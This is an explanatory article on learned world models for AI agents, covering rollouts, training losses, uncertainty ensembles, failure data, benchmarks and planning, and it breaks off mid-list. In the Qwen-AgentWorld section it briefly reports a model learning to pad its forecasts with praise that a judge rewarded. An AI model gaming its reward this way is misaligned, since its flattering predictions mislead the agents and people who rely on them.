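# Agents That Predict What They Will Observe: Lookahead with Learned Models and Prediction Error as a Warning Sign

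## What it means for an agent to predict its next observation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings step by step to carry out a task. Examples include a robot arm that clears a table, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that operates a web browser. Many agents only react to what they observe. Others also have a learned model that forecasts what they will observe after a given action. Such an agent can reject an action before taking it if the predicted result is bad. After it acts, it can compare the forecast with what it observes. A large gap suggests a problem in the surroundings, in the agent's own hardware or software, or in the model itself.

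Researchers call such a model a world model, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how this can make it impossible to compare two papers that both report progress on "world models". A vision researcher may judge a model by how good its generated frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. For an agent that has to choose actions, the term is useful in a narrow sense, meaning a learned model that predicts what follows an action, given what the agent has seen and done so far.

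### Observations and states

The agent and its surroundings take turns. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, say a camera image or the text of a web page. It picks an action $a_t$, the surroundings change, and a new observation $o_{t+1}$ arrives. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the running record as a history,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

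which grows by one action and one observation at every turn.

The state $s_t$ is how the surroundings actually are, and an observation may show only part of it. In cart-pole balancing, a standard exercise, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turning. cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov* describes a version, set out by the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990, in which the controller sees only the position and the angle. A pole at rest in the upright position and a pole swinging fast through it then give the same observation, although they need different pushes. The controller can distinguish them only by using earlier observations.

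This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state changes according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, each observation comes from $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, and the agent sees only the observations. The most it can infer about the state from its history $h_t$ is a distribution, $p(s_t \mid h_t)$, called the belief state.

Software agents have the same problem. A browser agent sees a shop's page as it last loaded but cannot see the shop's database, so an item can sell out while the page still shows it in stock. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) studies agents that run on language models and treats actions and observations as strings of text. In place of the belief state, it uses the task description and as much recent history as fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. Observations that no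 longer fit in the window are not used in the prediction.

### The definition

A world model assigns a probability to each possible next observation:

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The same formula serves very different systems. *Compression Forcing* (2026), for instance, applies it to video, where each observation is a frame of pixels.

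Zhu also spells out what the model has to approximate. For a single fixed environment, the true distribution is

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \iint p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, p(s_t \mid h_t, a_t)\, ds_t\, ds_{t+1}.$$

From right to left, the factors describe what the current state probably is, how the action changes it, and what the agent observes in the new state. A neural network need not compute these separately, but an error in any of them can make the prediction wrong.

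To help an agent choose what to do, a prediction must depend on the action the agent would take. A model can continue a video accurately and still not help an agent choose between turning left and turning right. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists conditioning on actions among the properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor.

A model trained on recorded actions can mispredict what happens when the agent takes the same actions itself. Suppose the data show people tidying a kitchen where the plates lie face down. People put a plate away unwashed only after feeling that its hidden face is clean, and the camera sees that face only once the plate stands in the cupboard. A model trained on these recordings will predict that a plate put away unwashed is clean, but a robot that puts plates away unwashed without feeling them will often find dirty ones in the cupboard. In the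 formula, the problem is in the term $p(s_t \mid h_t, a_t)$, because the recorded action carries information about the state that the history lacks. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) writes $\mathrm{do}(A=a)$ for an action that someone imposes and $A=a$ for one that merely occurs in the data. A model that predicts well from logged actions also predicts the results of the agent's own actions only if the data cover those actions well enough and a sound causal argument connects the logged actions to the agent's.

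A forecast can be uncertain because the model has not learned enough, for example about a type of tap that never appeared in its data. More data could reduce this model (epistemic) uncertainty, but more data of the same kind cannot remove inherent (aleatoric) randomness, such as whether a wet plate slips. This randomness is one reason to predict a distribution, since a model that gives a single answer may blend several possible futures into one.

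A world model also differs from a policy, a value function and a hand-built simulator, which are often used alongside it. A policy, which Zhu writes as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ with $g$ for the task, takes in a history and returns an action, whereas a world model takes in a history and an action and returns an observation. A value function returns the total future reward expected from a state. This number can be used to rank two states, but it doesn't predict what happens next, so it can't be checked against the next camera image. A hand-built simulator does predict what happens next, but it uses rules that engineers wrote down, such as the equations of rigid-body physics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid. A learned model's validity depends on the data and on how well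 the model generalizes from them, which is harder to check.

### A plate on its way to the cupboard

Suppose a household robot has to put a clean plate in the cupboard. It has just picked up a plate, and its camera shows dried sauce on it. One possible action is to wash the plate under the tap. For that action, the world model gives a one-step forecast of the next camera image. With invented numbers, the forecast might be a probability of 0.90 for a wet, clean plate in the gripper, 0.08 for a wet plate with some sauce left on it, and 0.02 for an empty gripper and a plate in the sink.

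One step is too short to show why washing is worth the trouble. After it the plate is still nowhere near the cupboard, and carrying it straight there would look like faster progress. So the robot computes a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted step becomes part of the input to the next:

$$\hat{p}(o_{t+1}, o_{t+2}, o_{t+3} \mid h_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}) = \prod_{k=0}^{2} p_\theta(o_{t+k+1} \mid h_{t+k}, a_{t+k}).$$

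The history $h_t$ contains only real observations, while $h_{t+1}$ and $h_{t+2}$ include observations that the model produced. For the actions wash, carry and place, the most likely chain is a clean plate in the gripper, then an open cupboard, then a clean plate on the shelf. If the last two predictions have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, the whole chain has a probability of 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.83. A rollout for carry, place and step back ends with a stained plate on the shelf, so the robot chooses to wash. Both rollouts have a horizon of three steps. Chu and colleagues put one-step prediction and multi-step simulation on separate levels of capability, because accurate single-step predictions do not guarantee that a chain stays coherent.

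The robot now washes the plate, and the camera shows a wet plate with sauce along the rim. This differs only mildly from the forecast, since the model had given this outcome an 8% probability. The rest of the rollout assumed a clean plate, so the robot discards it and plans again from the real image. Zhu describes this as the usual practice, called model predictive control, in which an agent plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes, and replans.

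If the camera had shown a plate as dry and stained as before, an outcome the model assigned almost no probability, washing it again would be a poor response, because the water may be off, the arm may not have moved, or the camera may have frozen on an old frame. To distinguish a mild prediction error from an alarming one, the agent needs a score for the error and a threshold.

### What a forecast is good for

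The most direct use of a forecast is to choose the next action, and an agent that does this needs the model for as long as it works. A 2016 safety proposal called "model lookahead" would use forecasts to reward an agent for the states its plan is predicted to reach. Developers can also use the model earlier, to train the policy on imagined experience. This experience consists of rollouts generated by the model, so it causes no physical wear or damage. The finished policy may never use the model again, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can retain biases from the imagined experience.

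A world model can also test a trained policy. The policy sends its actions to the world model and receives predicted observations in return. Trials on real robots are the most trustworthy test, but *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that they are slow and expensive. Testing places demands on the model that training does not. In *DreamTest* (2026), for example, the model has to generate an episode from a chosen starting configuration and predict whether the trained agent would fail in it.

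How far such tests can be trusted is an open question. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three robot policies on three tasks (putting a banana into a box, putting a block into a bowl, and turning a marker), with 5 real runs and 11 simulated runs for each policy on each task. Both world models tended to make the tasks easier than they really were, although the improved one tracked the real differences between the policies more closely. Five real runs for each policy on each task is a small sample, but an error in this direction is the worrying kind, because a policy can pass in the model and then fail on the robot.

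An agent can detect faults by comparing its forecast with what it observes, even if it doesn't use the forecast to plan. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of five functions for both computer-using agents and robots: perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify. When the observed effect of an action differs from the anticipated one, the agent can revise its belief about the task or change the rest of its plan. Chu and colleagues add the possibility of revising the model itself when its predictions keep failing. Researchers rarely measure anticipation or verification separately from task success. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, 5 explicitly test anticipation and 3 test verification.

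### Origins

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. An organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is an arrangement of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. An engineer can likewise work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building the bridge and sending a train over it. Craik also recognised that a working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

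Control engineers arrived at prediction error as a warning sign by a separate route. The Kalman filter estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, for a system with known linear equations $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + w_t$ and $o_t = Cs_t + v_t$, where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. At each step it predicts the next measurement and then corrects its estimate $\hat{s}$ of the state when the measurement arrives. The difference between the two,

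$$r_t = o_t - C(A\hat{s}_{t-1} + Ba_{t-1}),$$

is the residual, which engineers also call the innovation. While the equations describe the system correctly, the innovations are white noise, with no pattern from one step to the next. Krishnan (1981), in *Fault detection by adaptive nonlinear filtering*, explains what happens when a fault develops: the filter cannot track it, large errors build up in the state estimate, and the innovations stop being white. Statistical tests on innovations were already an established method by the time of *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), which covers them alongside filters that engineers had designed to be sensitive to specific failures.

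The Kalman filter needs its equations in advance. Around 1990, several researchers had the agent learn them instead. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, described two interacting recurrent networks (networks with a memory of earlier inputs), a model and a controller, for tasks in which the observation does not reveal the state. At the same 1990 conference, Thrun, Möller and Linden presented *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, which contains an early rollout. Their method feeds the first planned action into a learned network, which predicts the next state and reward. It then feeds in the predicted state with the second action, and continues this way for $N$ steps. The $N$ predicted rewards measure the quality of the plan. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990 and 1991) combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in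 a single loop.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) returned to the pairing of model and controller, using larger networks and raw images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first system to train successfully inside a model's own predictions at scale from pixels. In their agent, a vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A memory network predicts the next list, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, where $h_t$ now denotes the network's internal memory instead of the full history. A small controller chooses the action.

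Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random driving in a car-racing game and trained the vision and memory networks on them without any information about reward. They then trained the controller, which has only 867 parameters. When it could read only $z_t$, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and it averaged 632 points over 100 trials. Adding $h_t$ raised the average to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The controller used no rollouts here and only read the memory network's internal state. That state also holds information about the past, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from foresight and how much from recall. In a second experiment, using a game whose player must dodge fireballs, they trained the controller entirely on rollouts from the memory network, which they called a dream, and the resulting policy also worked in the actual game.

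## Choosing what to predict and training the predictor

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent predicted a compressed version of each frame of its racing game rather than the frame itself. Anyone who builds a world model has to choose what it will predict, and the choice affects both how much computation a forecast takes and what the forecast can show. For example, if the target leaves out broken plates, the forecast won't show one however long the model is trained.

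### What the model predicts

The most literal target is the next camera image, or a stretch of video. People can judge such a forecast by eye, and the agent can compare it directly with the frame that arrives. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early robot system, Deep Visual Foresight, that predicted future pixels from the robot's actions and used the predictions to plan. However, generating images takes a lot of computation, and a per-pixel loss weights every pixel equally. A model can therefore score well by reproducing the pattern on a worktop, which covers thousands of pixels, while leaving out a shard of glass that covers a dozen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add in *Towards Safe World Models* that a realistic image may hide errors of cause and effect.

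PlaNet (2019) and its successor Dreamer predict a compressed internal state instead. Ha and Schmidhuber had trained the vision and memory networks separately, each with its own loss. Dreamer merges the two into one jointly trained model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains. The design, which PlaNet introduced, is the recurrent state-space model. Its internal state has a memory $m_t$, which contains no randomness and carries information across many steps, and a random part $z_t$, which lets the model represent several possible outcomes:

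$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p_\theta(\hat z_t \mid m_t), \qquad z_t \sim q_\theta(z_t \mid m_t, o_t).$$

The model draws $\hat z_t$ before it receives the observation, and $z_t$ afterwards. During a rollout no observation arrives, so the model feeds $\hat z_t$ back into itself. The training loss at each step is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(o_t \mid m_t, z_t) - \log p_\theta(r_t \mid m_t, z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(z_t \mid m_t, o_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_t \mid m_t)\big),$$

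where $r_t$ is the reward. The first two terms push the internal state to hold enough information to redraw the observation and predict the reward. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is large when the forecast was far from the estimate that the model formed after it saw the observation. PlaNet searches for good actions with this model while the agent runs, whereas Dreamer trains a policy and a critic on rollouts. Neither has to draw a picture at each imagined step, which makes rollouts cheap. The price is that a hazard can disappear in the compression, or merge with something harmless, and nobody can easily see this by looking at the numbers.

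A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, drops the redrawing altogether. An encoder turns frames into features, lists of numbers that describe each patch, and a predictor forecasts the features of frames it has not seen. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-JEPA 2* that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the position of every leaf on a tree, and that a pixel loss makes it devote effort to the leaves. Without redrawing, however, an encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every frame identical features, which would be useless. V-JEPA 2 guards against this by computing the target features with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which the loss does not adjust directly.

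Some evidence supports this idea. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a probing study in which the prediction objective, not reconstruction, accounted for how relevant a video model's internal state was to actions. But the encoder now determines which details to leave out. It may discard a thin cable or a clear puddle, and the forecast includes no picture in which a person could notice the omission.

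MuZero, a game-playing system that uses its model inside a tree search, predicts only what the search needs: the reward, the value and a first guess at the best move. Its loss does not tie its internal state to observations, so it doesn't use capacity on visual details that are irrelevant to those predictions. Suppose a household robot earns reward for each plate in the cupboard and none for the condition of the floor. Futures with and without a puddle then have the same value, so nothing in training makes the model distinguish them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. MuZero's target guarantees at most that the state is sufficient for the task. It also gives the agent little to check, since the reward is the only prediction the agent can compare directly with something it receives from the environment.

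Software agents can predict text, such as a whole web page, a short description of what an action would change on the page, or the output of a command. A whole page is usually represented as an accessibility tree, the outline of buttons, links and labels that browsers supply to screen readers. WebDreamer, a planner for web agents, uses descriptions of changes, which are much shorter than a page but depend on knowing what came before. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which reran WebDreamer, reports that the released code gives the model no history. The paper's version adds a text record of the steps already taken.

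Each form of text can leave out something important. A description of a change can skip a side effect, such as a box that signs the buyer up for monthly deliveries. An accessibility tree may omit a warning that appears only inside an image. Command output can leave out even the main effect. On Linux, `rm -r` normally deletes a folder and prints nothing, so a model can predict the blank output perfectly without predicting the loss of the files. A designer who cares about deletions has to include them in the prediction target, for instance by adding a list of the files that the command would change.

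### Training step by step

Training starts from a record of transitions, each containing a history $h_t$, an action $a_t$ and the observation $o_{t+1}$ that followed. The developers encode the observation as a target $x$, which may be a list of numbers or a string of tokens (the word fragments used by language models). The network takes the history and action as input and outputs a prediction. The loss measures how bad that prediction was, and an optimiser changes the network's parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats over millions of transitions.

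For numerical targets, the network can output a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each of the $d$ numbers in $x$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this Gaussian gave to what really happened:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i^2\right] + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

If the model misses the position of a plate by 2 cm, the loss, leaving out the constant, is 2.0 for a predicted standard deviation of 1 cm, 1.19 for 2 cm, and 2.32 for 10 cm. The loss is therefore higher when the predicted uncertainty is too small or too large. If the designers fix the variance in advance, only the squared error matters, and the model no longer learns to estimate its uncertainty. V-JEPA 2 minimizes the absolute difference between predicted and actual features, so it too gives a single prediction with no measure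 of uncertainty. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version of the architecture, although *From Generation to Simulation* notes that tests of it have not gone beyond theory and toy experiments.

For text, the target is a string of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}, h_t, a_t).$$

Developers can train a model on the record of an agent's work with the same loss they use for ordinary language models. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Zhu observes that developers can use such a record to train both world modelling and action choice, depending on how they order and condition it. To train a world model, they compute the loss on the observations and treat the actions as given.

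So far every prediction starts from a real history. During a rollout the model has to read its own earlier predictions, which contain small errors of a kind it never met in training, and these can grow from step to step. Many developers therefore add a loss on rollouts. Starting from a real $x_t$, the model predicts $K$ steps in a row from the recorded actions, and the loss compares each result with what happened:

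$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat x_{t+k}, x_{t+k}), \qquad \hat x_{t+k} = f_\theta(\hat x_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat x_t = x_t.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for a single step. Assran and colleagues use $K = 2$ for their robot model and compute the loss only on the last step. Training on longer rollouts takes more compute.

### Uncertainty from a variance or an ensemble

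The variance in the Gaussian loss mostly captures inherent randomness. If wet plates slide by varying amounts, the network should predict a wide spread. On a surface that never appeared in the data, however, the network has to extrapolate the variance too, and the value it predicts may be too small.

An ensemble addresses this gap. The developers train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting parameters and often on a different random resample of the data. Where data are plentiful the networks learn to agree. Where data are missing, nothing forces them to agree, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of model uncertainty. With $B$ networks, the variance of the combined forecast splits into two parts:

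$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{inherent randomness}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose three networks predict how far a plate will slide, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm. On a familiar steel rack, their means are 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm. The first term, the average variance, is 4, and the second, the variance of the means, is about 0.007, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the sliding itself. On an unfamiliar rubber mat, their means are 4, 10 and 16 cm. The first term is still 4, but the second rises to 24. More data from rubber mats would reduce the second term. PETS, a planning method from 2018, trains an ensemble of this kind and passes sampled trajectories through it, so its comparison of plans accounts for uncertainty about the model.

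Disagreement between the networks only reveals errors they don't share. The networks usually have the same architecture and train on the same recordings, so flaws in the recordings can cause the same error in all of them. Sampling several answers from a single language model doesn't fix this either, because the samples come from the model's own predicted distribution of outcomes, which may be wrong.

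### Why the data must include failures

An agent uses its model to predict the results of actions it may never take. To reject a bad action, it needs a model trained on some bad actions, and recordings of competent people or well-trained policies contain few.

Removing failures from the data makes this worse. Imagine that engineers log 1,000 attempts by a robot to carry a wet plate. In 900 attempts the robot grips the plate firmly, and 855 plates reach the cupboard. In the other 100 it grips lightly, and 30 plates reach the cupboard while 70 break. The engineers then keep only the successful attempts, perhaps because they also want to train a policy to imitate them. The remaining data contain 30 light grips, and all 30 end with a plate on the shelf. If $p$ is the probability of success that the model predicts for a light grip, the loss on those cases is

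$$-30\log p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1$. With the failures put back, it becomes

$$-30\log p - 70\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.30$, the true rate. The first model rates the light grip above the firm one if the light grip is also a little quicker. Testing on held-out data would not expose the error, because held-out data that passed the same filter contain no broken plates, and the model would score 100%. An ensemble would not expose it either, since every member has seen 30 successes out of 30. If the robot had never tried a light grip at all, the members might at least have disagreed.

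Several teams have designed their training data with this in mind. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a mix of sequences that accomplish a task and sequences drawn evenly from the whole dataset. They trained the policy to imitate the successful sequences, but trained the predictor only on the evenly drawn ones, "to avoid optimistic generations". Assran and colleagues kept failed attempts in the data for their robot model, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the same for the text models in *From Word to World*.

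Li and colleagues also tested how much the variety of behaviour in the training data matters, using a text environment about science experiments. They trained one world model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. They then let other agents solve tasks inside each model and replayed the actions in the real environment. For GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent that was not among the four, the replayed success rate was 0.49 times its normal success rate with the first model and 0.81 times with the second. For the four agents that supplied the mixed data, the average ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Variety helped most with unfamiliar and clumsy behaviour, which is when an agent most needs a warning.

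### Models of text and computers

*From Word to World* tests whether a language model can stand in for a text environment. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 40,000 runs each in ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (the science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures), and 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. For StableToolBench, a set of calls to software tools, they used 160,000 public examples. They then trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response and whether the task had succeeded. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

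Training on transitions made a large difference. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 77% of the steps in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 99.9% and 98.6%. The trained model reached only 79% in WebShop and 49% in StableToolBench, where the range of possible responses is much wider. A shop's search results, for example, depend on its stock, which a model can't work out from a general understanding of shops. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 runs in the three environments with fixed rules, but was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench.

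*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers a wider range of settings: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. All observations are text, including those from the three graphical settings. One of its two models has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and the other has 397 billion, with 17 billion active.

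Training had three stages. The Qwen team first trained the model with the cross-entropy loss on more than 10 million recorded interactions, along with professional texts on law, medicine and other fields, since predicting what a hospital's system will display requires some medical knowledge. Many tools repeat their input, which teaches the model little, so the team compared the words in each action with those in the response and counted only 5% of the tokens in turns that just repeated the input. The second stage used 7,094 examples in which the model reasons about the outcome before predicting it. The last stage was reinforcement learning. A language model scored each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and short programs checked some of the answers. The team weighted the two rewards nine to one.

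During reinforcement learning, the model learned to put praise into its forecasts, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge scored those forecasts higher. This bias is especially harmful in a model that an agent consults before acting, because it makes actions look as though they will work. The team countered it with the programmed checks and a stricter judge, which gives no credit for praise where only an exact match should count.

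The team removed graphical runs disrupted by CAPTCHAs or HTTP errors from the training data. They also removed steps in which the screen did not change after an action, because these would teach the model to copy the old screen. This filtering is sensible for learning what actions do, but it leaves few failed clicks in the training data, so the model may predict that nearly every click works.

On 2,170 test predictions, the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, slightly above the 58.25 of GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. The gains over the same Qwen models before this training were larger, from 54.74 to 58.71 for the larger model and from 47.73 to 56.39 for the smaller one. Web search was the hardest setting for every model, with a best score of 37.82, and factuality remained the weakest of the five qualities throughout reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, reinforcement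 learning on terminal data alone raised the terminal score by 14.2 points and the software engineering score by 11.5. The Qwen team attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond. Some of the gain may instead come from learning what the judges reward, because training and testing used the same five qualities.

### Models of robots and games

V-JEPA 2 separates learning how the world looks and moves from learning what a robot's actions do. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder, with up to 1 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video with no action labels. The task was to predict the features of hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position,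 orientation and opening. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted features come closest to the picture's.

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It reached a target position in every trial. It picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. For this pick-and-place task, it also received pictures of two intermediate goals. In one laboratory the team ran the same tests with Cosmos, a video-generating model that they had adapted to the robot. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials. This result favours predicting features over predicting pictures, but it isn't conclusive, because there were only ten trials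 per task and the two models differ in much besides what they predict. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to the position of the camera, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *RoboJEPA*, which they published in October. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video in all. The average error of nine-step rollouts in unfamiliar scenes followed a curve,

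$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation spent on training and $E$ is the error that remains however much is spent. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the larger ones closely. The floor $E$ belongs to the training method, however, and not only to the world: when the team lengthened the training rollouts from 2 steps to 10 and added sharper images, the estimate of $E$ fell. On a real arm with only a picture of the final goal, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%.

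Dreamer 4 predicts compressed frames that it can turn back into pictures. Its tokenizer, with 400 million parameters, learns to compress video by redrawing frames from which random patches are missing. Its dynamics model, with 1.6 billion, learns to remove noise. In training, Hafner and colleagues mix a compressed frame $z$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $z_\tau = (1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau z$, and the network has to recover $z$ from this mixture, the other frames and the actions. In its simplest case the loss is

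$$\mathcal{L} = (0.9\tau + 0.1)\,\lVert f_\theta(z_\tau, \tau, a) - z\rVert^2,$$

which gives more weight to lightly corrupted frames, from which there is more to learn. To forecast a frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes, fast enough to run in real time on one graphics processor.

Hafner and colleagues trained their model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the model. Over 1,000 one-hour games, the policy made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, without having practised in the real game. Labelling the players' actions in only 100 of the 2,541 hours improved the model's picture accuracy 85% as much as labelling them in every hour. Unlabelled video can therefore supply much of the knowledge the model needs, although this result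 comes from one game with fixed controls. The model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause in its predictions.

### Testing the predictor

One-step accuracy is the simplest test. The model receives a real history from runs that it was not trained on, and the testers compare its prediction with what came next. Multi-step accuracy requires a rollout, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues recommend that testers report the error at every horizon, because a single average hides drift. Li and colleagues measured something close to what an agent needs. They let agents complete tasks inside the world model, replayed the actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by the rate that the agents achieve when they work in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost. For the 7-billion-parameter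 model, averaged over seven agents, the two tests give different rankings:

| Environment | One-step exact matches | Replay success relative to normal success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The model scores lower on single-step exact match in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its rollouts are far more reliable in TextWorld. Many of the TextWorld mismatches are probably harmless, because the same room can be described in different words and exact match accepts only one version. In WebShop, a wrongly predicted search result leads the agent to pursue a product that the shop doesn't have.

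Testers need to measure accuracy on rare events separately from overall accuracy. If one plate in 200 breaks, a model that never predicts a breakage is still right 99.5% of the time. Testers can report the share of breakages that the model predicted, and how often it predicted one that did not happen. A test with 2,000 plates contains only about 10 breakages, so if the model predicts 8 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Testers can stage failures to get more cases, as long as these resemble the failures that occur in use.

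A model can pass all of these tests and still not improve a decision. Wang, Cheng and colleagues call a model "actionable" only if an agent does better with it than without it, under the same controller and computing budget. RoboJEPA shows that lower prediction error does not always mean better planning. On simple reaching tasks, planners did better with models that had lower error. When an appliance blocked the direct path, the link between error and planning was weak, and a planner did better with a 300-million-parameter model than with a one-billion-parameter model. The link became strong only after Zholus and colleagues trained models on ten-step rollouts, because the task required predicting a whole detour and the earlier models had been trained on only two steps.

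A model's errors matter for safety only when they change a choice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a test for such errors. Testers give a reference model and a second model the same situation and the same set of plans, then list the safety judgements that follow from each model, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest. If the two lists differ anywhere, the second model's error is decision-critical.

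A forecast may pass this test even if it gets the colour of every tile wrong, but may fail if it shifts the edge of the table by 3 cm. The result depends on which plans the testers include, so changing the planner can change whether a model passes.

A predictor's usefulness also depends on the rest of the agent. The Qwen team trained the same agent in two simulators, one run by their large world model and the other by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model with a lower prediction score. On a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the agent improved by 4.3 points with the world model and 1.3 with the general model, so the better predictor was more useful on this benchmark. But *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* found that forecasts added little for agents that already had tutorials. A tutorial may already contain much of what the agent would otherwise have to predict.

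## Comparing actions by their predicted results

An agent that consults its world model while it works repeats the same loop at every step. It proposes several actions or plans, predicts the result of each, scores the predictions, carries out the first action of the best plan, and observes what happened. The loop only helps if the predictions depend on the action, and *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026) reports that world models can make excellent predictions without taking the action into account.

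### Model-predictive control

In model-predictive control, the agent looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the highest predicted score,

$$J(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+H})\right].$$

The average runs over the model's rollouts for that sequence, $r$ is the predicted reward, and $V$ estimates the value of the last predicted state. Without $V$, the agent ignores everything that happens after the horizon.

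The simplest search draws $N$ random action sequences, computes rollouts for each, and picks the best sequence. This works for short plans. With 5 possible actions and 10 steps, however, there are about 9.8 million sequences, so 1,000 random draws have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any particular one.

The cross-entropy method uses the results of early draws to decide where to look next. For actions made of numbers, such as the distance and direction of a gripper movement, it works as follows:

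1. Start with a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the plan.
2. Draw $N$ plans from these Gaussians and score each one with rollouts.
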